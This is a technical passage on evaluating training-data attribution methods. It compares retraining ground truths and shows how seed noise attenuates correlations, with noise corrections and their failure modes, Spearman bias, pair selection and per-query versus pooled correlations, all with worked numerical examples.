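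The objection to the PBRF is that it favours influence functions by design. Wei and colleagues describe its objective as non-standard and tailored to be closer to influence functions. The objective also contains the estimator's damping constant $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ changes the ground truth. A correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF therefore shows that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the model were retrained without the example.

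For a two-layer network on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates correlated at 0.98 with the PBRF and at -0.10 with cold-start retraining (the milder of two published figures). If both figures rest on the same pairs, the Pearson correlation between the PBRF and that retraining must lie between -0.30 and 0.10. The PBRF cannot substitute for a single retraining run for this network, although an average over many runs might agree with it better.

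The same criticism partly applies to further training. Wei and colleagues restrict it to removing one example at a time, partly because gradient methods approximate that case, and Grad-Dot's early lead follows from the setup. Still, further training uses the ordinary training loss, and the low similarities on images and text show that the setup doesn't guarantee gradient methods a good score.

The distributional approach answers this objection better. It keeps actual retraining as the standard and requires more of it, so the test takes more compute but is no more lenient. Its weakness is that someone responsible for one deployed model may care about that model and not about an average over models that nobody will use. For that person, further training or a shared seed provides a more relevant ground truth.

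A ground truth is therefore easier to defend if the user chose it for a purpose before seeing which method scores best against it. If the user replaces retraining with a ground truth that needs less compute, they can check it directly by retraining over several seeds for a small set of examples and correlating the two ground truths. In the table, $k$ is the number of removed examples, $s$ the number of seeds and $m$ the number of subsets.

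| What the user wants to know | Ground truth | Training runs | Methods it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would this training procedure produce on average without the example? | Retraining from scratch, averaged over seeds | $s(k+1)$ | Methods that average over several models; influence functions if the objective is convex |
| How would this particular run have gone without it? | Retraining with a shared seed | $k+1$ | Unrolled differentiation, SOURCE |
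| How sensitive is a finished model to the example? | Further training, with a control and averaging | up to $s(k+1)$, usually short | Grad-Dot at first; influence functions hold steadier |
| Would another step on the example help the query now? | One additional step | none; $k$ gradient steps | Grad-Dot |
| Is an influence function computed accurately, or which examples matter if other predictions stay put? | PBRF | $k$, from the final model | Damped influence functions |
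| What happens when a large random part of the data is missing? | Random subsets, scored by the LDS | $m$, or $ms$ with seeds | Scores that add up well over groups, above all datamodels |
| Does the example change the spread of outcomes as well as the average? | Distribution over seeds | $s(k+1)$, with $s$ possibly in the hundreds | Unrolled differentiation |

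## Measuring and correcting for noise in the ground truth

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different losses on a query. This variation lowers the correlation between attribution scores and retraining results, even when the scores are perfect. A few runs per subset are often enough to measure the variation and correct for it. When a single example is removed from a large dataset, the variation is usually too large to correct for.

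### Why two runs on the same data differ

A run's seed fixes its initial weights, batch order and any random changes to the inputs or the network during training. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) studies the effect of changes as small as one bit in the initial weights. Differences between runs seemed to accumulate during training, but models trained on CIFAR-10 for anywhere between 50 and 2,000 epochs varied about equally from run to run.

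Two training runs can have almost the same overall accuracy and still disagree about individual images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that some of this disagreement follows from calibration. Suppose 70% of a large group of trained networks classify each image in a set as "cat", and 70% of those images really are cats. The group is then well calibrated on these images, but 30% of the networks disagree with the rest on each one. This disagreement affects attribution more than accuracy, because attribution is done for one query at a time.

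In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) measured how much attribution changes from run to run. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s (1,000 training images from MNIST) or handwritten As from Bs (about 800 from CoMNIST). For each of 200 queries, they scored all training examples with two different seeds and computed the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. The figures are averages of these correlations.

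| Score | New initial weights, MNIST | New initial weights, CoMNIST | New data order, MNIST | New data order, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.112 | 0.004 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.849 | 0.826 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.617 | 0.933 | 0.645 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.931 |

The leave-one-out effects from one seed barely predict those from another. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining should not serve as a gold standard for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond to such findings that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Their own experiment supports this, since averaging over hundreds of seeds revealed the signal. A short calculation shows how both results can be true.

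### How noise lowers a correlation

Let $S$ be the data left after a removal, which can be a random subset or the full training set minus one example. Let $F(S)$ be the model's output on the query, averaged over all possible seeds. A single run with seed $\xi$ gives

$$f(S, \xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S, \xi),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every $S$. An attribution method predicts $G(S)$, and the user compares it with $\bar f_R(S)$, the average output of $R$ runs. Assume that the runs have independent seeds, which also have nothing to do with the randomness in the attribution scores.

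1. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves the covariance alone: $\text{Cov}(G, \bar f_R) = \text{Cov}(G, F)$.
2. The noise does add to the variance of the outputs. With $\sigma_F^2$ for the variance of $F$ across removals and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the variance of the noise, $\text{Var}(\bar f_R) = \sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$.
3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

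$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(G, F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

This lowering of the correlation is called attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Here $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. The formula does not depend on the number of removals, so testing more of them makes the observed correlation more precise but leaves it too low.

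Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ by retraining many models on random halves of the data. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, using 300 subsets with 40 seeds each. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and the small version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which contains Wikipedia text. Each of these two tasks used 400 subsets with 20 seeds each. The median $\lambda$ over queries was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. The table shows the correlation that would be measured if the true correlation were 0.60.

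| Task | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

A method that scores 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on QNLI with one seed per subset could therefore be equally good on both. The CIFAR-10 ground truth may be noisier because those models started from random weights, while the language models all started from the same pretrained weights.

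These figures are for a typical query. The ratio varies between queries, so the formula is only approximate when applied to a score averaged over many queries.

### The highest reachable correlation

A perfect method has $r_{\text{true}} = 1$, so the highest correlation it can be expected to reach is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, the maximum correlation $r_{\max}$ is 0.48 with one seed per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. The number of seeds needed for a chosen maximum is $R = \lambda r_{\max}^2/(1 - r_{\max}^2)$. A maximum of 0.95 requires 32 seeds per subset on CIFAR-10, 4 on WikiText-2 and 2 on QNLI.

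Another way to find the maximum, without estimating $\lambda$, is to average the outputs over one set of $R$ seeds, average them again over a separate set of $R$ seeds, and correlate the two lists. Both lists contain the same signal with independent noise, so their expected correlation is $1/(1 + \lambda/R)$, and the maximum is its square root. By this rule, Karthikeyan and Søgaard's correlation of 0.043 for new initial weights on MNIST implies a maximum of about 0.21, so even a perfect prediction of the average effects would have correlated only weakly with the results from one of their seeds.

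They also tested whether averaging over seeds helps. They averaged each score over 20 models with different initial weights and data orders, did the same with another 20, and correlated the two sets of averages.

| Score | MNIST, single models | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single models | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
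| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | -0.011 |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

For leave-one-out effects on MNIST, averaging over 20 seeds raises the highest reachable Pearson correlation to about 0.77. The formula predicts that going from 1 seed to 20 would raise the agreement from 0.238 to 0.86, but it rose only to 0.595. One possible reason is that these figures are averages over queries. If some queries have a strong signal and others almost none, 20 seeds add little for the first group and are still too few for the second. The Spearman correlation rose only from 0.050 to 0.130, so most of the ranking was still noise. On CoMNIST, averaging over 20 seeds produced no measurable gain.

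A score can agree closely between seeds and still be wrong, because it can repeat the same error in every run. Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted mislabelled images with a hidden marker in the training data and checked whether the averaged scores identified them for queries with the same marker. Every averaged score did so on MNIST. On CoMNIST, TracIn and Grad-Cos succeeded, but Grad-Dot failed despite its agreement of 0.865.

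When results are averaged over seeds, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, states that estimating one leave-one-out effect to within an error of $\sigma$ requires training at least on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, or $n/\sigma^2$ for all $n$ training examples.

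Averaging over retraining runs also discards information about how an effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) compares two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but removing the first is better for someone who will retrain once, and removing the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

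### Why single removals are much noisier than random halves

Vary and colleagues measured their ratios on random halves of the data. Removing one example changes the output far less than removing half the data, but the random seed adds about as much noise in both cases. If the effects of examples are additive, the difference in signal is easy to calculate.

Write the average output as $F(S) = a_0 + \sum_{j \in S} a_j$, where $a_j$ is the contribution of example $j$, and let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance of these contributions over the training set. Removing example $j$ lowers the output by $a_j$, so the signal variance over single removals is $\sigma_a^2$. A random half contains $n/2$ examples drawn without replacement, and the standard formula for the variance of such a sum gives

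$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{j \in S} a_j\Big) = \frac{n}{2} \cdot \frac{n/2}{n-1}\,\sigma_a^2 \approx \frac{n}{4}\,\sigma_a^2.$$

The signal variance is therefore $n/4$ times as large for halves as for single removals, so if the noise variance is the same, the noise-to-signal ratio is $n/4$ times as large for single removals. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, so $n/4$ is 12,500, and the ratio of 3.43 for halves becomes about 43,000 for single removals.

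| Task | $n$ | $\lambda$, halves | $\lambda$, single removals | $r_{\max}$, one seed | Seeds for $r_{\max} = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | about 43,000 | 0.005 | about 14,300 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 0.19 | about 2,400 | 0.02 | about 790 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | about 450 | 0.05 | about 150 |

With one seed per removal, a true correlation of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 would appear as 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any practical number of removals.

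For subsets that keep a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the signal variance is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)n\sigma_a^2$. Removing a random tenth of the data instead of half would therefore raise the CIFAR-10 noise-to-signal variance ratio from 3.43 to about 9.5. Removing random groups of 100 would give about 100 times the signal variance of single removals, but the ratio would still be about 430.

The calculation rests on assumptions that don't hold exactly.

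- **Additive effects.** Duplicated examples break additivity, because random halves can omit both copies. They add to the variance over halves, so the true ratio for single removals could be even higher than the estimate.
- **Equal noise.** The noise variances come from models trained on half the data. If models trained on nearly all of it vary less between seeds, the estimate is too high.
- **Independent noise.** The calculation treats every run as having its own seed. Sharing seeds can reduce the noise that matters.
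- **Typical examples.** The variance $\sigma_a^2$ covers the whole training set. A user who removes only examples with unusually large effects of both signs will have a much stronger signal.

Small training sets also help, because each example has a larger effect on the model. This is one reason most published leave-one-out comparisons use a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

Random subsets can even work better for estimating the effects of single examples. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) rejects pairs of models that differ in one example because a single run is too noisy. It uses 400 models trained on random subsets and, for each example, compares the models trained on it with those that were not, so every model provides evidence about every example. Rankings from two separate sets of models agreed closely once each set had 96 models. However, memorization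 is an example's effect on the model's performance on that same example, which is usually far larger than its effect on another query.

For ordinary effects, training on random halves still takes far fewer runs than removing images one at a time. Under the same assumptions, with $m$ models trained on random halves, the ratio of error variance to signal variance is about $n(1+\lambda)/m$ for every example at once. Bringing this ratio down to 1 on CIFAR-10 takes about 220,000 models. Removing the images one at a time would take about 43,000 runs for each of the 50,000 images, or over two billion in total, nearly ten thousand times as many. Both totals are out of reach for most users.

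### Sharing seeds across removals

Suppose a user trains with seed 1 on every subset, then with seed 2 on every subset, and so on. The noise from a seed then has two parts:

$$\varepsilon(S, \xi) = b(\xi) + e(S, \xi).$$

The offset $b(\xi)$ is the same for every subset. It may come from initial weights that make the model worse on this query whatever data it trains on. Adding the same number to every output doesn't change a correlation, so the offset has no effect. The remaining noise, $e(S, \xi)$, depends on how the seed and the data interact, and it still affects the correlation. If the offset makes up 90% of the noise variance, sharing seeds reduces $\lambda$ tenfold. For single removals on CIFAR-10, that would still leave a ratio of about 4,300.

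The offset may be a much smaller share than that. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the same initial weights for the runs with and without an example, but on MNIST the leave-one-out effects had a correlation of only 0.043 between seeds. That implies a noise-to-signal ratio of about 22 even without the offset, which fits the earlier point that runs with the same seed can diverge.

Shared seeds also change how the noise should be estimated. The variance between seeds on a single subset includes the offset, which has no effect on the correlation, so using that variance would overstate the noise and overcorrect. For WikiText-2, where the seeds are shared, Vary and colleagues subtract each seed's mean output over all subsets before estimating the noise. They warn that shared seeds can still make the errors on different subsets depend on each other, which their error bounds do not account for.

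### Estimating the noise and removing its effect

Averaging over more seeds reduces attenuation but uses training runs that could have gone to more subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train with as few as two seeds per subset, estimate the noise from how much the results differ between seeds, and correct the correlation for it. The procedure for one query is as follows.

1. Draw $M$ random subsets and train $R \geq 2$ models on each, with independent seeds.
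2. For each subset, compute the mean of the $R$ outputs and their sample variance, with divisor $R-1$.
3. Average these variances over the subsets. The result, $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, estimates the noise variance of a single run.
4. Compute the variance of the subset means, with divisor $M-1$, and subtract $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The remainder, $\hat\sigma_F^2$, estimates the signal variance.
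5. Compute the covariance between the subset means and the predictions. Divide it by $\hat\sigma_F$ and by the standard deviation of the predictions.
6. If the estimated signal variance or the variance of the predictions is zero or negative, return 0. Otherwise cut any result outside the range from -1 to 1 back to the nearest end.

A small example with invented numbers uses four subsets and two seeds.

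| Subset | Output, seed 1 | Output, seed 2 | Mean | Variance between seeds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The average variance between seeds is $12/4 = 3$. The variance of the four means is $20/3 = 6.67$, and the signal variance is $6.67 - 3/2 = 5.17$. The covariance with the predictions is 2.67, and the variance of the predictions is 1.67. The ordinary Pearson correlation is $2.67/\sqrt{6.67 \times 1.67} = 0.80$. Replacing the variance of the means with the signal variance gives the corrected correlation, $2.67/\sqrt{5.17 \times 1.67} = 0.91$.

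Vary and colleagues prove that the correction gives an error bound that shrinks faster as training runs are added. Suppose there are $N = MR$ runs in total. With plain averaging, the bound has one term that grows with $R$, because more seeds leave fewer subsets, and another, $\lambda/R$, that shrinks. The best choice of $R$ makes the bound proportional to $N^{-1/3}$. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the bound is proportional to $N^{-1/2}$. At these rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many runs with plain averaging and 100 times as many with the correction.

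In their experiments, plain averages levelled off below the noise-free score by about the amount the attenuation formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds. They took the reference scores from separate seeds, so shared noise could not account for the estimates agreeing with them.

The headline figure of 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings is for estimating the score that five seeds would give, rather than the noise-free correlation. Published linear datamodeling scores often use about five seeds per subset, so noise attenuates them too, and a fair comparison needs a five-seed score for the new method. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation and $\lambda$ from two seeds, then divide the correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \hat\lambda/5}$ to get the expected five-seed score. They convert the result from Pearson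 to Spearman with a formula that assumes jointly Gaussian values. This matched the accuracy of five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs, depending on the task and attribution method.

### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores depend on the seed too, because they come from a trained model. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST, using two data orders that were identical except that two images from the same class swapped places. One image's influence score was high when it came early and much lower when it came later.

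Averaging the scores of $E$ independently trained models reduces this noise in the same way as averaging retrained outputs. Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores from one model. The correlation of an average of $E$ models is approximately the correlation with noise-free scores divided by $\sqrt{1 + c/E}$. A user who has tested an average of $K$ models can then forecast the result for a larger number:

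$$r_E \approx r_K \sqrt{\frac{1 + c/K}{1 + c/E}}.$$

To estimate $c$, Vary and colleagues subtract one model's predictions from another's. This cancels the signal, so half the variance of the difference across subsets is the noise variance of one model. For example, if $c = 2$ and two models give a correlation of 0.30, the forecast for 20 models is $0.30 \times \sqrt{2/1.1} = 0.40$, and the limit with any number of models is 0.42. The user can then decide whether to train another 18 models.

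Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured Spearman score on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per set of scores, where the scores were so noisy that the forecast needed five sets to estimate $c$.

Correcting for retraining noise gives a fairer picture of the method because that noise is a defect of the test. Noise in the attribution scores is a defect of the method as used, so someone who will compute scores from one model should report the correlation for one model, not the higher value that averaging many might achieve. Averaging also doesn't always help. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested influence functions, two averages of 20 sets of scores had almost no correlation with each other. They used the exact inverse Hessian and noticed that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot, so a few extreme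 values may have dominated the averages.

### The bias of Spearman correlation with few subsets

The Spearman correlation is also too close to zero on average when there are few subsets, even if the outputs contain no noise.

The reason lies in how the formula uses ranks. The rank of subset $i$ is 1 plus the number of subsets below it. The Spearman formula multiplies each subset's rank in the predictions by its rank in the outputs, so it counts combinations of two comparisons: whether $i$ is above $j$ in the predictions, and whether $i$ is above $k$ in the outputs. When $j$ and $k$ are different subsets, these counts estimate the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets. When $j$ and $k$ are the same, they measure whether $i$ and $j$ come in the same order in both lists. That is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$: the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order.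 Adding up both kinds of term gives an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \frac{(M-2)\rho + 3\tau}{M+1}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, and it pulls the result down. Solving for $\rho$ gives the correction, which goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding (1948):

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

For $M = 10$ subsets with $\hat\rho = 0.40$ and $\hat\tau = 0.28$, the formula gives $(11 \times 0.40 - 3 \times 0.28)/8 = 0.445$. With 100 subsets and the same correlations, it gives 0.404. The formula requires at least three independently drawn subsets and no ties.

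The correction is right on average but can be wrong in individual cases. In the five-subset example of the linear datamodeling score, $\hat\rho$ was 0.9 and one of the ten pairs was in the wrong order, so $\hat\tau = 0.8$. The corrected value is $(6 \times 0.9 - 3 \times 0.8)/3 = 1$, which would mean a perfect ranking, even though one pair was in the wrong order.

Averaging over many queries reduces such errors but not the bias, so the correction matters most for scores averaged over thousands of queries. Vary and colleagues tested it with TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 queries, using the score from all 300 subsets as the reference. With the correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. Four subsets are unlikely to be as accurate with only a handful of queries. Because the queries share the same training runs, their errors are correlated,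 so 2,000 queries provide less evidence than 2,000 independent tests would.

### When the correction fails

The noise correction divides by the estimated signal standard deviation. If the signal is weak, that estimate can be close to zero by chance, and the corrected correlation can then take almost any value.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of training image difficulty within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using two seeds and about 500 images per class, and corrected for noise in both measures. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value for 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

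Li and Ni use reliability, the share of the variance that would reappear with new seeds, which is $1/(1 + \lambda/R)$ for retrained outputs. Their correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, so the square of the corrected correlation contains a factor of 1 over the estimated reliability. If the probability that this estimate falls in a small interval just above zero is proportional to the interval's width, the squared correlation has an infinite mean. They prove that this also holds when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds.

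Clipping the corrected correlation to the range from -1 to 1 makes the error finite, but it can still be large. In a simulation with 50 units, three seeds, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the mean squared error was 0.52 with the clipped correction and 0.12 with no correction.

Vary and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this because their error bound grows in proportion to $1 + \lambda/R$. The signal estimate is stable when $\lambda/R$ is 1 or 2 and there are hundreds of subsets, but not with single removals. For the CIFAR-10 ratio of 43,000, with two seeds and 300 removals, the standard error of the estimated signal variance would be about 2,500 times the signal variance, assuming Gaussian noise. About half the time, the estimate would be negative and the algorithm would return 0. That 0 would mean that the data contain too little signal to judge the method, not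 that the method has failed.

In some experiments, Vary and colleagues also keep the estimated signal variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. The correction can then at most double the Pearson correlation, so some attenuation remains whenever $\lambda/R$ is above 3.

Li and Ni correct the correlation only if an F-test shows that variation between units is significantly larger than variation between seeds. They then use an upper confidence bound on the reliability instead of the estimate, which makes the correction smaller. In the four-subset example above, the F-ratio is $2 \times 6.67/3 = 4.44$. Noise alone would produce a ratio above 4.19 one time in ten, so the example just passes at the 10% level. The estimated reliability is 0.775 and its upper bound is 0.958. Correcting for noise on the retraining side alone raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.82 with the upper bound,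 compared with 0.91 with the estimate.

This caution does little harm when the signal is weak and keeps most of the benefit of correcting when there are enough data. In the simulation with 50 units, the method declined to correct in 87% of runs and had the same error as no correction. With 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Li and Ni don't claim that the method is optimal, and for a true correlation of 0.8 another correction did better.

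The correction can also fail when the attribution scores and the retraining ground truth come from the same seed, because their errors may be correlated. The noise then adds to the covariance, which breaks the first step of the derivation, and dividing by the signal standard deviation enlarges the error further. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of the two difficulty measures from the same seed had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took the two measures from different seeds and the reliabilities from two more seeds, and their method raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

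For attribution, this means training the models used to compute the scores with different seeds from the retrained models. The exception is when a user wants to know how one particular run would have gone without an example. The seed's effect is then part of the answer, so both sets of models should share the seed, and the correction does not apply.

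## Selecting the pairs and pooling the correlations

Two people can use the same estimates and the same noise-free retraining results and still report very different correlations. This can happen if they look at different training examples, or if one computes a correlation for each query while the other computes a single correlation over all the pairs.

### Which examples to remove

Most comparisons remove only a few dozen examples to save compute. The neutral choice is a random sample, fixed before computing attribution scores. Many papers instead remove the examples that the method ranks highest, since users look at those first and their effects should be easier to distinguish from noise. This changes the spread of the estimates, which changes the correlation.

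Suppose the true effects rise linearly with the estimates, with the same scatter everywhere, and the Pearson correlation over all training examples is $r$. If the estimates of the selected examples have $u$ times the standard deviation of the full set, the correlation among them is

$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

A small $u$ lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction. The table shows the formula's results for a method with $r = 0.60$ and Gaussian scores. Each row after the first is for a selection of 5% of the training set.

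| Examples removed | $u$ | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All, or a random sample | 1 | 0.60 |
| Highest scores | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Largest scores in absolute value | 2.36 | 0.87 |
| Scores around the 30th percentile | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Selecting by absolute value raises the correlation because it keeps the strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples and drops the rest. The size of these changes depends on the distribution of scores. With Laplace scores, which have heavier tails, selecting the highest 5% would give a correlation of 0.47 instead of 0.27.

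Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, encountered the problem in the last row of the table. They trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST and, for each query, removed the 100 training images with the highest influence scores and another 100 around the 30th percentile. The correlations were high for the top images and much lower for the others. They concluded that influence estimates are precise only for the top influential images. But they also mention that the scores around the 30th percentile varied less, and a narrow range of scores would give a low correlation even if the method were equally accurate there.

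Selecting examples by one method's rankings can also bias a comparison against that method. Suppose two methods both correlate at 0.60 with the truth and make unrelated errors. Among the 5% of examples that the first method ranks highest, its correlation falls to 0.27, while the second method's falls only to 0.53.

*ZOIF* (2026) compares gradient-free influence estimates with ordinary gradient-based ones on a language model with about a billion parameters. Each method picks its top 10,000 training examples, and the Spearman correlation covers only the examples that both picked. The correlation ranges from 0.27 to 0.41 across four variants. The two lists overlap by 16% to 27%, so the correlation leaves out at least 73% of each list. The overlap is the more informative figure here, and neither figure involves retraining.

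Nguyen and colleagues suggest evaluating methods only on pairs whose true effect is large compared with its variation between runs. This is reasonable for testing whether a method works when there is an effect to detect. However, choosing pairs by their true effect tends to keep large effects of both signs, so the correlation will usually be higher than for typical pairs. The runs used to pick the pairs should also be separate from those used to score the method. Otherwise, the selection favours pairs whose effects looked large by chance.

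A random sample rarely includes the few training examples that matter most to a query. It is best to remove a random sample and a top-ranked sample and report the two correlations separately.

### Within each query or over all pairs

With several queries, one can compute a correlation across training examples for each query and average these correlations, or compute a single correlation over all query-example pairs. An invented example shows how much the two results can differ.

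| Query | True effects | Estimates | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | -1 | -1 |
| B | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | -1 | -1 |
| Both, pooled | all six | all six | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The method ranks the training examples exactly backwards for each query, yet over all six pairs it looks excellent by Pearson correlation and fair by Spearman.

The reason is that the covariance has two parts. Let $a_{qj}$ and $b_{qj}$ be the true effect and the estimate for query $q$ and example $j$, with $k$ examples per query. Then

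$$\sum_{q,j}(a_{qj} - \bar a)(b_{qj} - \bar b) = \sum_{q,j}(a_{qj} - \bar a_q)(b_{qj} - \bar b_q) + k\sum_q(\bar a_q - \bar a)(\bar b_q - \bar b),$$

where $\bar a_q$ and $\bar b_q$ are the means for one query. The first part measures agreement within queries and comes to -4 here. The second measures agreement between the query means and comes to 150. Their sum is 146, and dividing by the total variation of 154 on each side gives 0.95. Nearly all of the pooled correlation comes from the method's knowing that query B has larger effects than query A.

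For the Spearman correlation, the pooled ranks are 1 to 6 for the true values and 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 for the estimates. The squared differences sum to 16, so $\rho = 1 - 96/210 = 0.54$. This is lower than the Pearson correlation because ranking shrinks the gap between the two queries.

Pooling can also make a good method look bad. If the estimates were 11, 12, 13 for query A and 1, 2, 3 for query B, the Pearson and Spearman correlations would both be 1 within each query, but -0.95 and -0.54 after pooling.

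Real comparisons have at least two sources of such differences between queries. One is the full model's loss, which is subtracted from every retrained loss to get the leave-one-out effect. If random variation made that model unusually bad on a query, all of the query's effects are too low by the same amount. This doesn't change the correlations within the query, but it can change the pooled ones. The other source is the length of the query's gradient, which Grad-Cos divides by and Grad-Dot doesn't. Within a query this length is a constant factor and changes neither coefficient, but it can change both when pairs are pooled. A pooled comparison of the two methods therefore partly tests how they scale each query's scores.

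Someone who wants to know which training examples affected a given answer needs the correlation within queries. The pooled correlation suits someone searching a whole dataset for the strongest pairs, and Nguyen and colleagues used it for their 135,000 pairs. A third option is to standardise the effects and estimates within each query before pooling them. If every query has the same number of examples, the pooled Pearson correlation then equals the average of the per-query Pearson correlations.

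An average over queries can hide large differences between them. In Basu and colleagues' small network, the Spearman correlation for the top-ranked images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. For eight queries together, they report a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78, but don't specify whether they averaged or pooled. Because results vary by query, the number of queries also matters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Koh and Liang reported results for only one.

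### Near-zero effects and ties

Most training examples have almost no effect on most queries. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that each of the 60,000 images in MNIST has about 1/400 of the weight of each of the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset. When the effects are small enough, their order is mostly noise.

Near-zero effects limit what the Spearman correlation can show. Suppose 10 of 100 removals have clear positive effects, and a method ranks those 10 correctly at the top. The other 90 effects are so close to zero that their measured order is random. The expected Spearman correlation is then only 0.27. Leaving out the 90 would avoid this problem, but it would also discard the evidence that the method doesn't rank useless examples highly. It is better to keep them and also report how many of the 10 the method ranks at the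 top.

Basu and colleagues measured these correlations on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two randomly chosen queries, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained the finished model for two more epochs after each removal. All the correlations were below 0.15. Training for two more epochs on the full dataset lowered the loss on one query by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Basu and colleagues suggest that such changes can hide the effect of removing one image. However, a change that is the same for all 50 removals would not affect the correlation for that query.

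Exact ties are rarer, but they can arise when the measured output is either right or wrong, or when software stores losses with few digits. For example, if the true effects are 0, 0, 0 and 5 and the estimates are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard method gives the three zeros their average rank of 2, and the Pearson correlation of the ranks is 0.77. The shortcut formula with squared rank differences, which assumes no ties, gives 0.80. Code that breaks ties by position in the file can give a value from 0.2 to 1, depending on their order.

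If all the effects for a query are equal, its correlation is undefined, and some software returns an error value. The average then depends on whether the user drops the query or counts it as 0, as Vary and colleagues do. Either choice is defensible if the paper reports how many queries are affected.

### Sampling error with 10, 50 and 500 removals

A correlation from a sample of removals differs by chance from the correlation over all examples. The usual confidence interval uses Ronald Fisher's transformation of the sample correlation $r$, $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k-3}$ for $k$ removals. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of $z$ and converting both ends back to correlations gives a 95% interval for one query.

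| Measured correlation | 10 removals | 50 removals | 500 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.63 to 0.63 | -0.28 to 0.28 | -0.09 to 0.09 |
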